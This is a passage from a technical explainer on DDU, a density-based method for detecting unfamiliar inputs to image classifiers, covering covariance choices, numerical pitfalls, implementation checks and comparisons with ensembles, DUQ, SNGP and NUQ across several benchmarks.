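The first term in the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ lies from the class mean relative to the spread of the class. The determinant term lowers the density of widely spread classes. The last term depends only on the number of features, $d$.

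Where a block widens the network, its shortcut needs extra channels, for example filled with zeros, because pooling does not change the number of channels. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues trained for 350 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. Fitting the Gaussians to the trained network's features requires no further training and no out-of-distribution images.

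The calculation has to stay in logarithms because, with 640 features, the constant term alone contributes a factor of $e^{-588}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The standard method is to compute each class's log density, subtract the largest from all of them, exponentiate and sum the results, then take the logarithm and add the largest back. Log densities can also be positive, because a tight cluster can have a density far above 1. In one experiment, VGG-16 gave log densities between about 1,000 and 3,000, so a threshold chosen for one network is meaningless for another.

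Scoring adds little time. The work for one image grows with $Cd^2$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ the number of features. For CIFAR-100 with 640 features, that is about 41 million multiplications. Mukhoti and colleagues also applied DDU to networks that label every pixel of a photograph, treating each training pixel as a data point for its class. One pass took 264 milliseconds with DDU, 275 with the plain softmax and 876 with an ensemble of three. The small difference between DDU and the softmax is presumably measurement noise, since DDU does more work.

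### The decision rule

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0). Each class has an identity covariance matrix, so its standard deviation is 1 in every direction. A softmax layer trained on enough of this data would learn the correct class probabilities, which give the entropies below.

| Feature vector | Softmax entropy | Log density | Decision |
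|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.003 | −2.5 | Familiar and clear |
| (2, 0) | 0.693 | −3.8 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (0, 6) | 0.003 | −20.5 | Unfamiliar |
| (2, 6) | 0.693 | −21.8 | Unfamiliar |

The point (2, 0) is halfway between the classes, so its entropy is the maximum for two classes. Its log density is $-\log 2\pi - 2$, about −3.8, which is not far below the value at a class centre. The point (0, 6) is six standard deviations from the nearest centre, and its density is about 18 million times lower than that of (2, 0). Yet its entropy is as low as at (0, 0), because moving up or down changes the squared distance to both centres equally, so the class probabilities stay the same.

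DDU checks the density first. If the density is low, it treats the input as unfamiliar, and the user should not trust the label or the softmax entropy. If the density is high, the entropy separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones. The order matters at (2, 6), where entropy alone would suggest an ordinary ambiguous input. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that ambiguity has no meaning for an input that could never occur in the training distribution, because such an input has no true class probabilities.

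How well DDU separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones depends on the distance between the class centres. If the centres were 12 apart instead of 4, the point halfway between them would have a log density of −19.8, and DDU would classify it as unfamiliar. This is reasonable if no training images fell there. If ambiguous images are common in training, they widen the Gaussians and raise the density between the centres, although a single Gaussian may describe such a class poorly.

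### Sharing one covariance matrix

Fitting Gaussians to a classifier's features was not new. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class its own mean but used one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. To estimate it, they averaged over every training image's deviation from its own class mean. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

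$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Lee and colleagues chose a shared covariance matrix because of a link with the softmax. When two Gaussians have the same covariance, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for both and cancels when the class probabilities are computed. The remaining expression is linear in $z$, as in a softmax layer. From this, they infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians. The inference is only suggestive, because many other distributions lead to the same class probabilities. In the worked example, the cancelled term contains the height of the point, which is what makes (0, 6) unfamiliar.

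Their better evidence was that assigning each image to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as the softmax. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the distance had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the largest softmax probability. Two additions raised it further:

- Input pre-processing changes every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class, then scores the altered image. This gave 0.983, at the cost of a gradient calculation and another pass for each image.
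- A feature ensemble computes the distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum, with weights learned on validation samples. This gave 0.984, and both additions together gave 0.991.

Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that the method needed these additions because it was trained without anything to prevent feature collapse. They also object to its being tuned on unfamiliar images, although Lee and colleagues report that tuning on training images alone worked about as well.

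A shared covariance matrix describes the features poorly when classes differ in spread. Suppose there is one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for class A, and mean 20 and standard deviation 5 for class B. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 25, which is 13. Inputs at −5 and 25 are both 5 from the nearest mean, so both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25/13, or 1.9. But −5 is five standard deviations from A's mean, while 25 is only one from B's. With a separate variance for each class, the log density is −13.9 at −5 and −3.7 at 25.

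Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two choices on networks with spectral normalisation.

| Training data and network | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, shared covariance | AUROC, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | SVHN | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.825 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | SVHN | 0.925 | 0.875 |
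| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.689 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet, Wide-ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet-O | 0.642 | 0.731 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 0.617 | 0.713 |

Separate matrices did much better except on SVHN, where a shared matrix led by 0.050. The shared matrix is estimated from more data (50,000 images instead of 500 per class on CIFAR-100), which could explain its lead. But with the same networks, separate matrices did better on Tiny-ImageNet, so the amount of data cannot be the only factor.

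The ImageNet-O figures come from the version that Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2023. In an earlier version, DDU scored only 0.594 with ResNet-50, although the networks had the same accuracy. The score for the ensemble's predictive entropy also rose between the versions, from 0.512 to 0.603, so the difference is more likely to come from a change in the test than from a change in how they fitted the Gaussians.

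The shared matrix remains popular, often with feature vectors rescaled to equal length, as in *Mahalanobis++*. The reason for rescaling, according to *MahaVar* (2026), is that rescaled features fit the Gaussian assumption better. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) specifies that the user must rescale the training features before computing the means and covariance, and then rescale each test image's features the same way.

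### Why the Gaussians do not choose the label

The mixture could also supply class probabilities, since Bayes' rule gives $q(c \mid z) = \pi_c\, q(z \mid c)/q(z)$. That would make the softmax layer redundant. DDU keeps it because the best Gaussians for density are generally not the best ones for class probabilities, a problem that Mukhoti and colleagues call objective mismatch. Their Proposition 5.3 follows from splitting the loss for an image with label $y$:

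$$-\log q(y, z) = -\log q(y \mid z) - \log q(z)$$

The first term on the right is low when the class probabilities are accurate, and the second is low when the density fits the features. Computing a mean and covariance for each class minimises the sum. At that minimum the slopes of the two terms cancel, so unless both slopes are zero, some small change to the Gaussians would improve one term and worsen the other.

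Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with points from three Gaussian clusters, where 4% of the labels are wrong. The fitted Gaussians must overlap widely to represent the resulting uncertainty about labels, but Gaussians that wide describe the actual clusters badly.

| What the fit minimises | Loss for class probabilities | Loss for density |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | 0.179 | 5.300 |
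| The sum, as in DDU | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Density only | – | 4.707 |

DDU's fit is nearly as good for density as the best possible fit, but clearly worse for class probabilities. The last row lists no loss for class probabilities because a fit that ignores the labels doesn't necessarily match one Gaussian to each class.

On a real network the conflict was milder. With a normalised Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified 95.88% of images correctly and the softmax 95.97%. But the Gaussians had a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the softmax. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, reduced the softmax's calibration error to 0.85% without affecting the density.

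The proposition has limits. Both terms can reach their minimum together if the classes form well-separated clusters, as they nearly do in CIFAR-10. The proposition also applies only to mixtures with one Gaussian per class. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that placing a narrow Gaussian on every training point would avoid the conflict, at least on the training data. Still, keeping the softmax layer takes no extra work, because it already exists after training.

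### Dirty-MNIST

Standard datasets contain too few ambiguous images to show why a detector needs two scores. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary MNIST digits with artificial ambiguous ones:

1. They took a generative network that turns digits into short codes and back, blended the codes of two different digits, and decoded the result into a new image.
2. An ensemble of MNIST classifiers gave each image class probabilities, from which they drew several labels at random. A blend of 3 and 8 could appear once with each label.
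3. They used the ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images that resembled no digit.
4. They balanced the selection within each class so that it covered a wide range of entropies.

The 60,000 ambiguous training images and the 60,000 from MNIST make 120,000 in all, with another 20,000 for testing.

The normalised ResNet-18's density score separated these digits almost perfectly from FashionMNIST clothing. Its softmax entropy achieved an AUROC of only 0.830 because the clothing's entropy overlapped heavily with that of the ambiguous digits. However, clear and ambiguous digits had similar densities, so distinguishing them required entropy. The two scores together could be used to separate clear digits, ambiguous digits and clothing.

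The choice of data somewhat favours this result. Mukhoti and colleagues selected ambiguous digits to which an ensemble gave spread-out probabilities with little disagreement between its members, so softmax entropy was likely to be high on them. They did, however, train new classifiers for the experiment instead of reusing the ensemble. Clothing is also very unlike digits, so unfamiliar handwritten symbols would have been a harder test for the density.

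Active learning is a better test of the separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues say it is arguably the task where epistemic uncertainty matters most directly. The network learns something new from a label for an unfamiliar image, but little from another label for an ambiguous digit.

Mukhoti and colleagues began each run by training a network on 20 clear digits. In each round, they added the five images with the highest uncertainty scores from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, then retrained the network, stopping at 300 images. A ResNet-18 reached 70% accuracy after 240 images with DDU's density score, but peaked at 50% with softmax entropy. The mutual information of an ensemble of three networks also worked well, but the ensemble's predictive entropy did worse than DDU, as did DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 network.

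DDU's advantage was smaller on a pool of clear MNIST digits. DDU needed 160 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, softmax entropy 245, the ensemble's predictive entropy 185 and its mutual information 155. This supports the explanation that softmax entropy did worse on the other pool because it selected too many ambiguous digits. However, that pool had an extreme ratio of 60 ambiguous images to every clear one, and the comparison did not include random selection.

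### When a class has too few images

A covariance matrix for 640 features is invertible only if it is estimated from more than 640 images, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives the general limit on the matrix's rank, which is the smaller of $n-1$ and $d$ for $n$ samples and $d$ features. The rank for one CIFAR-100 class is therefore at most 499, so at least 141 of the 640 directions show no variation. The matrix is singular, so $\Sigma_c^{-1}$ does not exist and the density is undefined.

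The usual solution is to add a small number $\varepsilon$, called jitter, to each diagonal entry. Fortuna, an uncertainty library from Amazon Web Services, contains an adaptation of the original DDU code. It first tries no jitter, then the smallest positive normal number in double precision, then $10^{-10}$, $10^{-9}$ and so on up to 0.1. It stops at the first value that gives a valid log density at every class mean, without checking how well the detector finds shift with that value.

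The choice of $\varepsilon$ can dominate the score. In a direction where the training images do not vary, the variance becomes $\varepsilon$, and a deviation of $\delta$ lowers a new image's log density by $\delta^2/(2\varepsilon)$. A deviation of 0.001 lowers it by 5,000 if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-10}$, but by only 0.005 if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-4}$. Familiar test images also deviate in these directions, because 500 images never cover every way a class can vary.

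The effect probably appears in a check by Mukhoti and colleagues. They trained normalised ResNet-18 networks (512 features) on increasingly large subsets of two datasets and averaged the log density over the test images.

| Training data | Images per class, about | Mean log density | Mean softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 120 | −270 trillion | 0.741 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 240 | −79 trillion | 0.658 |
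| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 1,200 | −1,279 | 0.830 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 500 | −1,715 | 0.319 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | −1,290 | 0.231 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | −325 | 0.275 |

Mukhoti and colleagues read this as evidence that density tracks epistemic uncertainty, since density rose with more data while entropy changed little. The CIFAR-10 rows offer some support. But the enormous jump on Dirty-MNIST came as the number of images per class passed the number of features, so much of it probably reflects the covariance matrices becoming invertible. Singular matrices do not always produce such extreme values, since the 10% subset of CIFAR-10 also had too few images per class and its values were less extreme. Mukhoti and colleagues also report that negative log density correlated with an ensemble's mutual information, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10, but each correlation comes from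 only three averages.

The active-learning runs had even less data. At 300 images, an average class had 30, so its covariance matrix had a rank of about 29 out of a possible 512. Selecting images by density still found useful ones, but the density mainly measured how far an image lay outside the few directions in which the labelled images varied. The covariance of a class with only one image is undefined, because the formula divides by $n_c - 1$, which is zero.

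Even with a large dataset, the class covariance matrices can be singular if the network has many features. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so all 1,000 matrices are singular. They also contain 4.2 billion numbers in total, which take up about 17 gigabytes in single precision, whereas one matrix shared by all classes takes up 17 megabytes.

Shrinkage is a more principled repair than jitter. It mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

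$$\Sigma' = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances, so the added term is scaled by their average. With variances of 4 and 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new variances are 3.8 and 0.2. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses the data to estimate the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies this method to a covariance matrix shared by all classes. A user of DDU could apply it to each class separately, but a more accurate covariance matrix does not guarantee better detection.

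*ReMaD* (2026) instead discards the directions with the smallest variances, where the Mahalanobis distance would magnify noise. It can therefore miss an unfamiliar image that differs from the training data only in a discarded direction. More training images do not solve every problem. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) argues that a few outlying training features can distort the covariance matrix, and adjusts it using the features of each incoming image.

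### Checking an implementation

A reversed sign is the most damaging error. Pseudo-code in the earlier version of the DDU paper stores the log density in a variable called epistemic uncertainty and flags an input when this value is above a threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of −10 would then flag the class centre, whose log density is −2.5, and accept the unfamiliar point, whose log density is −20.5. The uncertainty score should be the negative log density. If a test gives an AUROC far below 0.5, the sign is the first thing to check, because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.979 into 0.021.

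Mukhoti and colleagues write that they set the threshold at the 99% quantile of the training set's density and treat points below it as unfamiliar. Taken literally, this would reject 99% of the training images. They presumably mean the density that 99% of those images exceed. It is safer to set the threshold using held-out familiar images, particularly when the covariance matrices are nearly singular, because training images look more typical than new ones.

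Libraries may also compute something other than the mixture density. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* describes its score as the negative log-likelihood of a mixture, but the function returns only the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, divided by the number of features. Leaving out the determinants and class weights does not preserve the ranking when classes differ in spread, although a comment in the code justifies the omission by saying that it does. With the classes A and B from the earlier example, an input at 2.5 has a squared distance of 6.25 from A, and one at 30 has a squared distance of 4 from B, so the first seems less familiar. Their log densities are −4.7 and −5.2, which gives the opposite order.

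Fortuna keeps the determinants but omits the class weights. This omission changes the ranking only if some classes have more training images than others. Fortuna also substitutes 0 for any log density that is not a valid number. If normal values are around −300, an image whose calculation failed would look extremely familiar, so a user should count such failures before trusting the scores.

The four points in the worked example can be used to test an implementation quickly. With the example's two Gaussians, correct code returns scores of 2.5, 3.8, 20.5 and 21.8. Code that omits the class weights returns 1.8, 3.1, 19.8 and 21.1. Code that returns only the nearest squared distance divided by the number of features, which is two here, gives 0, 2, 18 and 20.

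## Detecting images from a different dataset

In 2020, DUQ roughly matched a five-network ensemble at distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the result didn't show how well DUQ would detect photographs that resemble the training images. When Mukhoti and colleagues introduced DDU, they added two tests of this kind, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

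### The main comparison

The table gives the AUROC for Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks, averaged over 25 runs. In each column heading, the training set comes first. The figures are the same in the January 2022 version of the paper and the version published in 2023.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
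| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

DUQ has no figures for CIFAR-100 training because it did not converge there.

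When trained on CIFAR-10, DDU and the ensemble perform almost equally well. On SVHN, DDU scores 0.9786 and the ensemble 0.9773, a difference smaller than either score's margin of error. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble leads by 0.008, which means it correctly ranks about eight more of every 1,000 random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. This lead is probably real, because the margins of error are much smaller, but few users would notice it.

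The only large difference was on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100, where DDU ranked about 80 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than the ensemble's predictive entropy. The ensemble's mutual information did slightly worse there than a single network's softmax entropy.

SNGP was less consistent. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet images better than softmax entropy did, but when trained on CIFAR-100, it did worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121), and SNGP showed the same pattern each time. The energy score stayed within 0.006 of softmax entropy in every column of the table.

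### DUQ against plain softmax entropy

All the networks in this table were trained on CIFAR-10. DUQ was worse than softmax entropy at detecting CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet images with all four networks. For SVHN images, whether DUQ was worse depended on the network.

| Network | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, DUQ | Tiny-ImageNet, entropy | Tiny-ImageNet, DUQ | SVHN, entropy | SVHN, DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
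| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.889 | 0.839 | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.887 | 0.862 | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.947 |

With DenseNet-121 the deficits are 0.002 and 0.003, so the two scores are practically tied. With ResNet-50 the deficits are 0.050 and 0.040, which is large for a method that also needs a new output layer and a gradient penalty.

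The comparison may have put DUQ at a disadvantage. Mukhoti and colleagues reused settings that van Amersfoort and colleagues had chosen for a ResNet-18 in the DUQ paper. The DUQ networks were also 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the softmax networks, and DUQ's shortfalls in accuracy and detection were both smallest with DenseNet-121. Better tuning might therefore have helped. Bias against DUQ is unlikely to explain the result, because van Amersfoort worked on both DUQ and DDU.

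Hofman and colleagues later trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and its original length scale, momentum and penalty weight. Its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.857, compared with 0.872 for an ordinary network. DUQ's good result on SVHN in 2020 therefore seems not to extend to near-OOD images, even with the network for which its settings were chosen.

### Does DDU match an ensemble?

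Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that DDU performs as well as a deep ensemble on several benchmarks. Their four networks and five pairs of datasets give 20 comparisons. DDU scores higher in 18 of them, even against the better of the ensemble's two scores. But only three of those leads are larger than 0.01, and all three are for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN.

| Network trained on CIFAR-100 | Softmax entropy | Ensemble of five, better score | DDU |
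|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.774 | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.820 | 0.851 | 0.887 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.859 | 0.884 | 0.884 |

DDU's score hardly changes from one network to another, but softmax entropy's score varies by 0.085. DDU's lead of 0.080 over softmax entropy in the main comparison was measured on the network where entropy did worst, and it disappears with DenseNet-121.

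The ensembles were also at a disadvantage because their members were trained without spectral normalisation, which DDU's network had. On this test, normalisation alone raised the softmax entropy score of one Wide-ResNet from 0.774 to 0.854, while adding four more networks without normalisation raised it only to 0.795. A single normalised network with softmax entropy would therefore have beaten the ensemble without any density estimate.

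The density score beat entropy on this test with or without normalisation, so we can't conclude that the density is useless. The comparison with ensembles is doubtful, because five normalised networks might have done much better than five ordinary ones.

Averaging five ordinary networks added 0.021 to the entropy score on SVHN. If averaging five normalised networks added the same amount, the ensemble would reach 0.875, the same as DDU. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same rough calculation gives the ensemble 0.840, compared with 0.831 for DDU. The actual gains may be smaller, because a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement. Testing normalised ensembles would settle this, and the experiment could also include an ensemble that averages the density scores of five DDU networks.

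Whether DDU matches an ensemble also depends on the type of network. On VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the density score did worse than a five-network ensemble on every pair of datasets, by 0.021 to 0.046, even with normalisation. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, the density score also did worse than the same network's softmax entropy. For residual networks, the evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that one DDU network detects unfamiliar images about as well as five ordinary networks without normalisation. This is still useful when there isn't enough compute for five networks.

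### Reruns by other groups

Kotelevskii and colleagues reran these methods in 2022 as baselines for their own, called NUQ (nonparametric uncertainty quantification). NUQ estimates the class probabilities for a new image from the labels of nearby training images in feature space, and gives closer neighbours more weight. Its epistemic uncertainty is

$$U_e(x) = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\tilde C\,\sigma^2(x)}{N\,p(x)}}$$

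where $N$ is the number of training images, $p(x)$ the density of training features around the new image, $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance of the labels there, and $\tilde C$ a constant that depends on how the weights fall with distance. Four times the density halves the uncertainty. Taken literally, the formula also gives zero if all the neighbours share one label, however far away they are, so an implementation needs a minimum value for $\sigma^2(x)$.

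Kotelevskii and colleagues ran two sets of tests. In one, they trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, tested them on SVHN, LSUN (photographs of rooms and buildings) and Smooth (blurred noise), and averaged the results over three random seeds. In the other, they trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-R contains paintings, drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-O contains photographs of other classes.

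| Score | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / LSUN | CIFAR-100 / Smooth | ImageNet / ImageNet-R | ImageNet / ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.778 | 0.836 | 0.291 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.829 | 0.865 | 0.837 | 0.844 | 0.519 |
| DUQ | 0.887 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.733 | 0.714 |
| SNGP | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.609 | 0.850 | 0.758 |
| DDU | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.971 | 0.801 | 0.741 |
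| NUQ | 0.897 | 0.923 | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.824 |

The SVHN column closely replicates earlier results from Mukhoti and colleagues, who used the same architecture and training set and measured 0.813 for softmax entropy, 0.834 for the ensemble's predictive entropy and 0.873 for DDU. Kotelevskii and colleagues report training their base networks with spectral normalisation. If their entropy scores came from those networks, normalisation cannot explain DDU's lead of 0.085 over entropy in the SVHN column.

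DUQ did much better here than in the comparisons by Mukhoti and colleagues, possibly because of two differences. Kotelevskii and colleagues had modified DUQ so that it would train on CIFAR-100. Their three unfamiliar datasets are also all far OOD, whereas in the earlier comparisons DUQ was most clearly behind on near OOD images. DUQ's results varied between seeds at least as widely on LSUN and Smooth as on SVHN.

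NUQ and DDU score almost the same on the three CIFAR-100 tests, as expected, since NUQ used a Gaussian mixture for $p(x)$ there, as DDU does. On ImageNet, NUQ used a kernel density estimate, which adds up a small contribution from each nearby training image and can follow irregular clusters. Kotelevskii and colleagues suspect that Gaussians fit ImageNet features poorly. That could explain NUQ's better results, but a rise from 0.801 to 0.995 on ImageNet-R is very large for a change of density estimate, and the result needs an independent rerun. Hofman and colleagues did not include NUQ among the 23 methods they compared in 2026.

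In 2024, Steger and colleagues reran DDU on the mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, with a harder set of unfamiliar images that added Japanese characters (KMNIST) and handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) to the clothing. They trained ResNet-18 networks and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Score | Clear digits against unfamiliar images | Ambiguous digits against unfamiliar images |
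|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.977 | 0.761 |
| SNGP | 0.947 | 0.739 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.990 | 0.939 |
| DDU | 0.998 | 1.000 |

DDU's AUROC on the ambiguous digits was 0.9996, too high for it to have done poorly on the handwritten characters. Steger and colleagues observe that ambiguous digits tended to have a higher density than clear ones, which made them easier for DDU to separate from unfamiliar images. When the familiar digits were ambiguous, AUROC fell by more than 0.2 for softmax entropy and SNGP, and by 0.051 for the ensemble. This is good evidence for using density when the training data contain many ambiguous images.

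For models trained on CIFAR-100, however, Steger and colleagues did not reproduce the high DDU scores of Mukhoti and colleagues. The singular covariance matrices may be part of the reason, because different ways of repairing them can produce very different scores. Neither group tested this explanation. Until someone does, a user with few images per class should not assume that DDU will work as well as Mukhoti and colleagues reported.

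Similar problems occur in text classification. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a language model on small samples of labelled sentences and tested whether each score could detect sentences outside the known categories. On two of the benchmarks, DDU sometimes did no better than the largest softmax probability. They attribute this to DDU's assumption that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, although small samples would also give poor covariance estimates.

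### ImageNet-O and how its images were selected

In a larger test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, tested them on ImageNet-O, and compared DDU with ensembles of three networks. The two versions of their paper give different AUROCs, probably because the test changed.

| Network | Version | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of three, predictive entropy | Ensemble of three, mutual information |
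|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2022 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.624 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 2022 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 2023 | 0.527 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| VGG-16 | 2022 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |
| VGG-16 | 2023 | 0.507 | 0.543 | 0.587 | 0.606 |

The order of the methods is nearly the same in both versions. DDU leads on the two residual networks, and the ensemble's mutual information leads on VGG-16. The size of DDU's lead is less certain. On ResNet-50, DDU beats mutual information by 0.040 in one version and 0.089 in the other. Kotelevskii and colleagues report 0.741 for DDU, which is closer to the 2023 figures.

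Softmax entropy is close to chance in every row, largely because ImageNet-O contains only images that a ResNet had classified confidently, which excludes the images that softmax confidence would have flagged.

Selecting images this way can push an AUROC below 0.5. Suppose the network gives every selected image a higher top probability than it gives 70% of the familiar images. If we pair each selected image with each familiar one, a score based on that probability ranks the selected image as more uncertain in at most 30% of pairs, so its AUROC cannot exceed 0.3. The selection usually lowers the AUROC of a different network by less, because that network will be less confident on some of the images.

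The results of Kotelevskii and colleagues fit this account. With softmax entropy, their single network had an AUROC of 0.291, far below chance, but their ensemble had 0.519. Their single network may have been more like the network used to select ImageNet-O, while the ensemble members may have repeated only some of that network's mistakes. They write that simple methods fail on ImageNet-R, but they seem to have swapped the names of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R in their text, since the figures in their table match the way ImageNet-O was selected.

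The images were chosen without using DDU's density, so DDU does not share this disadvantage. It would have a similar one on a set of unfamiliar images with unusually high density. ImageNet-O is therefore a fair test of whether density can detect unfamiliar images that the softmax classifies with high confidence, and DDU detects a useful share of them. But it does not reliably show which score is better on unfamiliar images that were not selected this way. On ImageNet-R, for instance, softmax entropy did better, scoring 0.836 to DDU's 0.801, although those images show familiar classes and a user may not want to flag them.

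### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues published the most recent broad comparison in November 2026 with their software library, probly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, running each method three times.

For CIFAR-10, the near OOD set is CIFAR-100, and the far OOD score is an average over MNIST, SVHN, textures and photographs of places. For ImageNet, the near OOD score is an average over two sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from classes easily confused with ImageNet's. NINCO has 5,879 images that people checked individually to make sure they show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The far OOD score is an average over textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

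| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten, mutual information | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

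There is no ImageNet result for DUQ.

On CIFAR-10, the benchmark results support the findings of Mukhoti and colleagues. DDU detects near images as well as the ensemble does and far images slightly better, even though this ensemble has ten members instead of five. DUQ and SNGP both do worse than the ordinary network.

On ImageNet, DDU scores 0.096 lower than the ordinary network on near images. On far images, it scores higher than the ordinary network but lower than the ensemble. With temperature scaling, the ordinary network does much better than DDU on near images and about equally well on far ones.

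One possible reason is where near images land in feature space. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as dog breeds. A breed missing from the training set may fall between two known breeds, where softmax entropy is high enough to flag the image, but density is also high because training images surround it, so density would miss it. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which are further apart, so an image between two of them is more likely to have low density.

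The covariance matrices may also contribute, since they are singular on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues did not test either explanation. Fitting one shared matrix to the same networks would be an easy way to check the second.

Hofman and colleagues advise practitioners that DDU is a sound alternative to ensembles when efficiency matters, and their CIFAR-10 results support this. For a classifier with hundreds of similar classes, however, their ImageNet results are a reason to try softmax entropy with temperature scaling first.

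The ensemble might also have scored higher on ImageNet with a different setup. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning, so their predictions had less room to differ than those of networks with separate random starts. Hofman and colleagues also measured the ensemble's uncertainty by mutual information, which Xia and Bouganis had found to work less well than predictive entropy on a similar ImageNet test.

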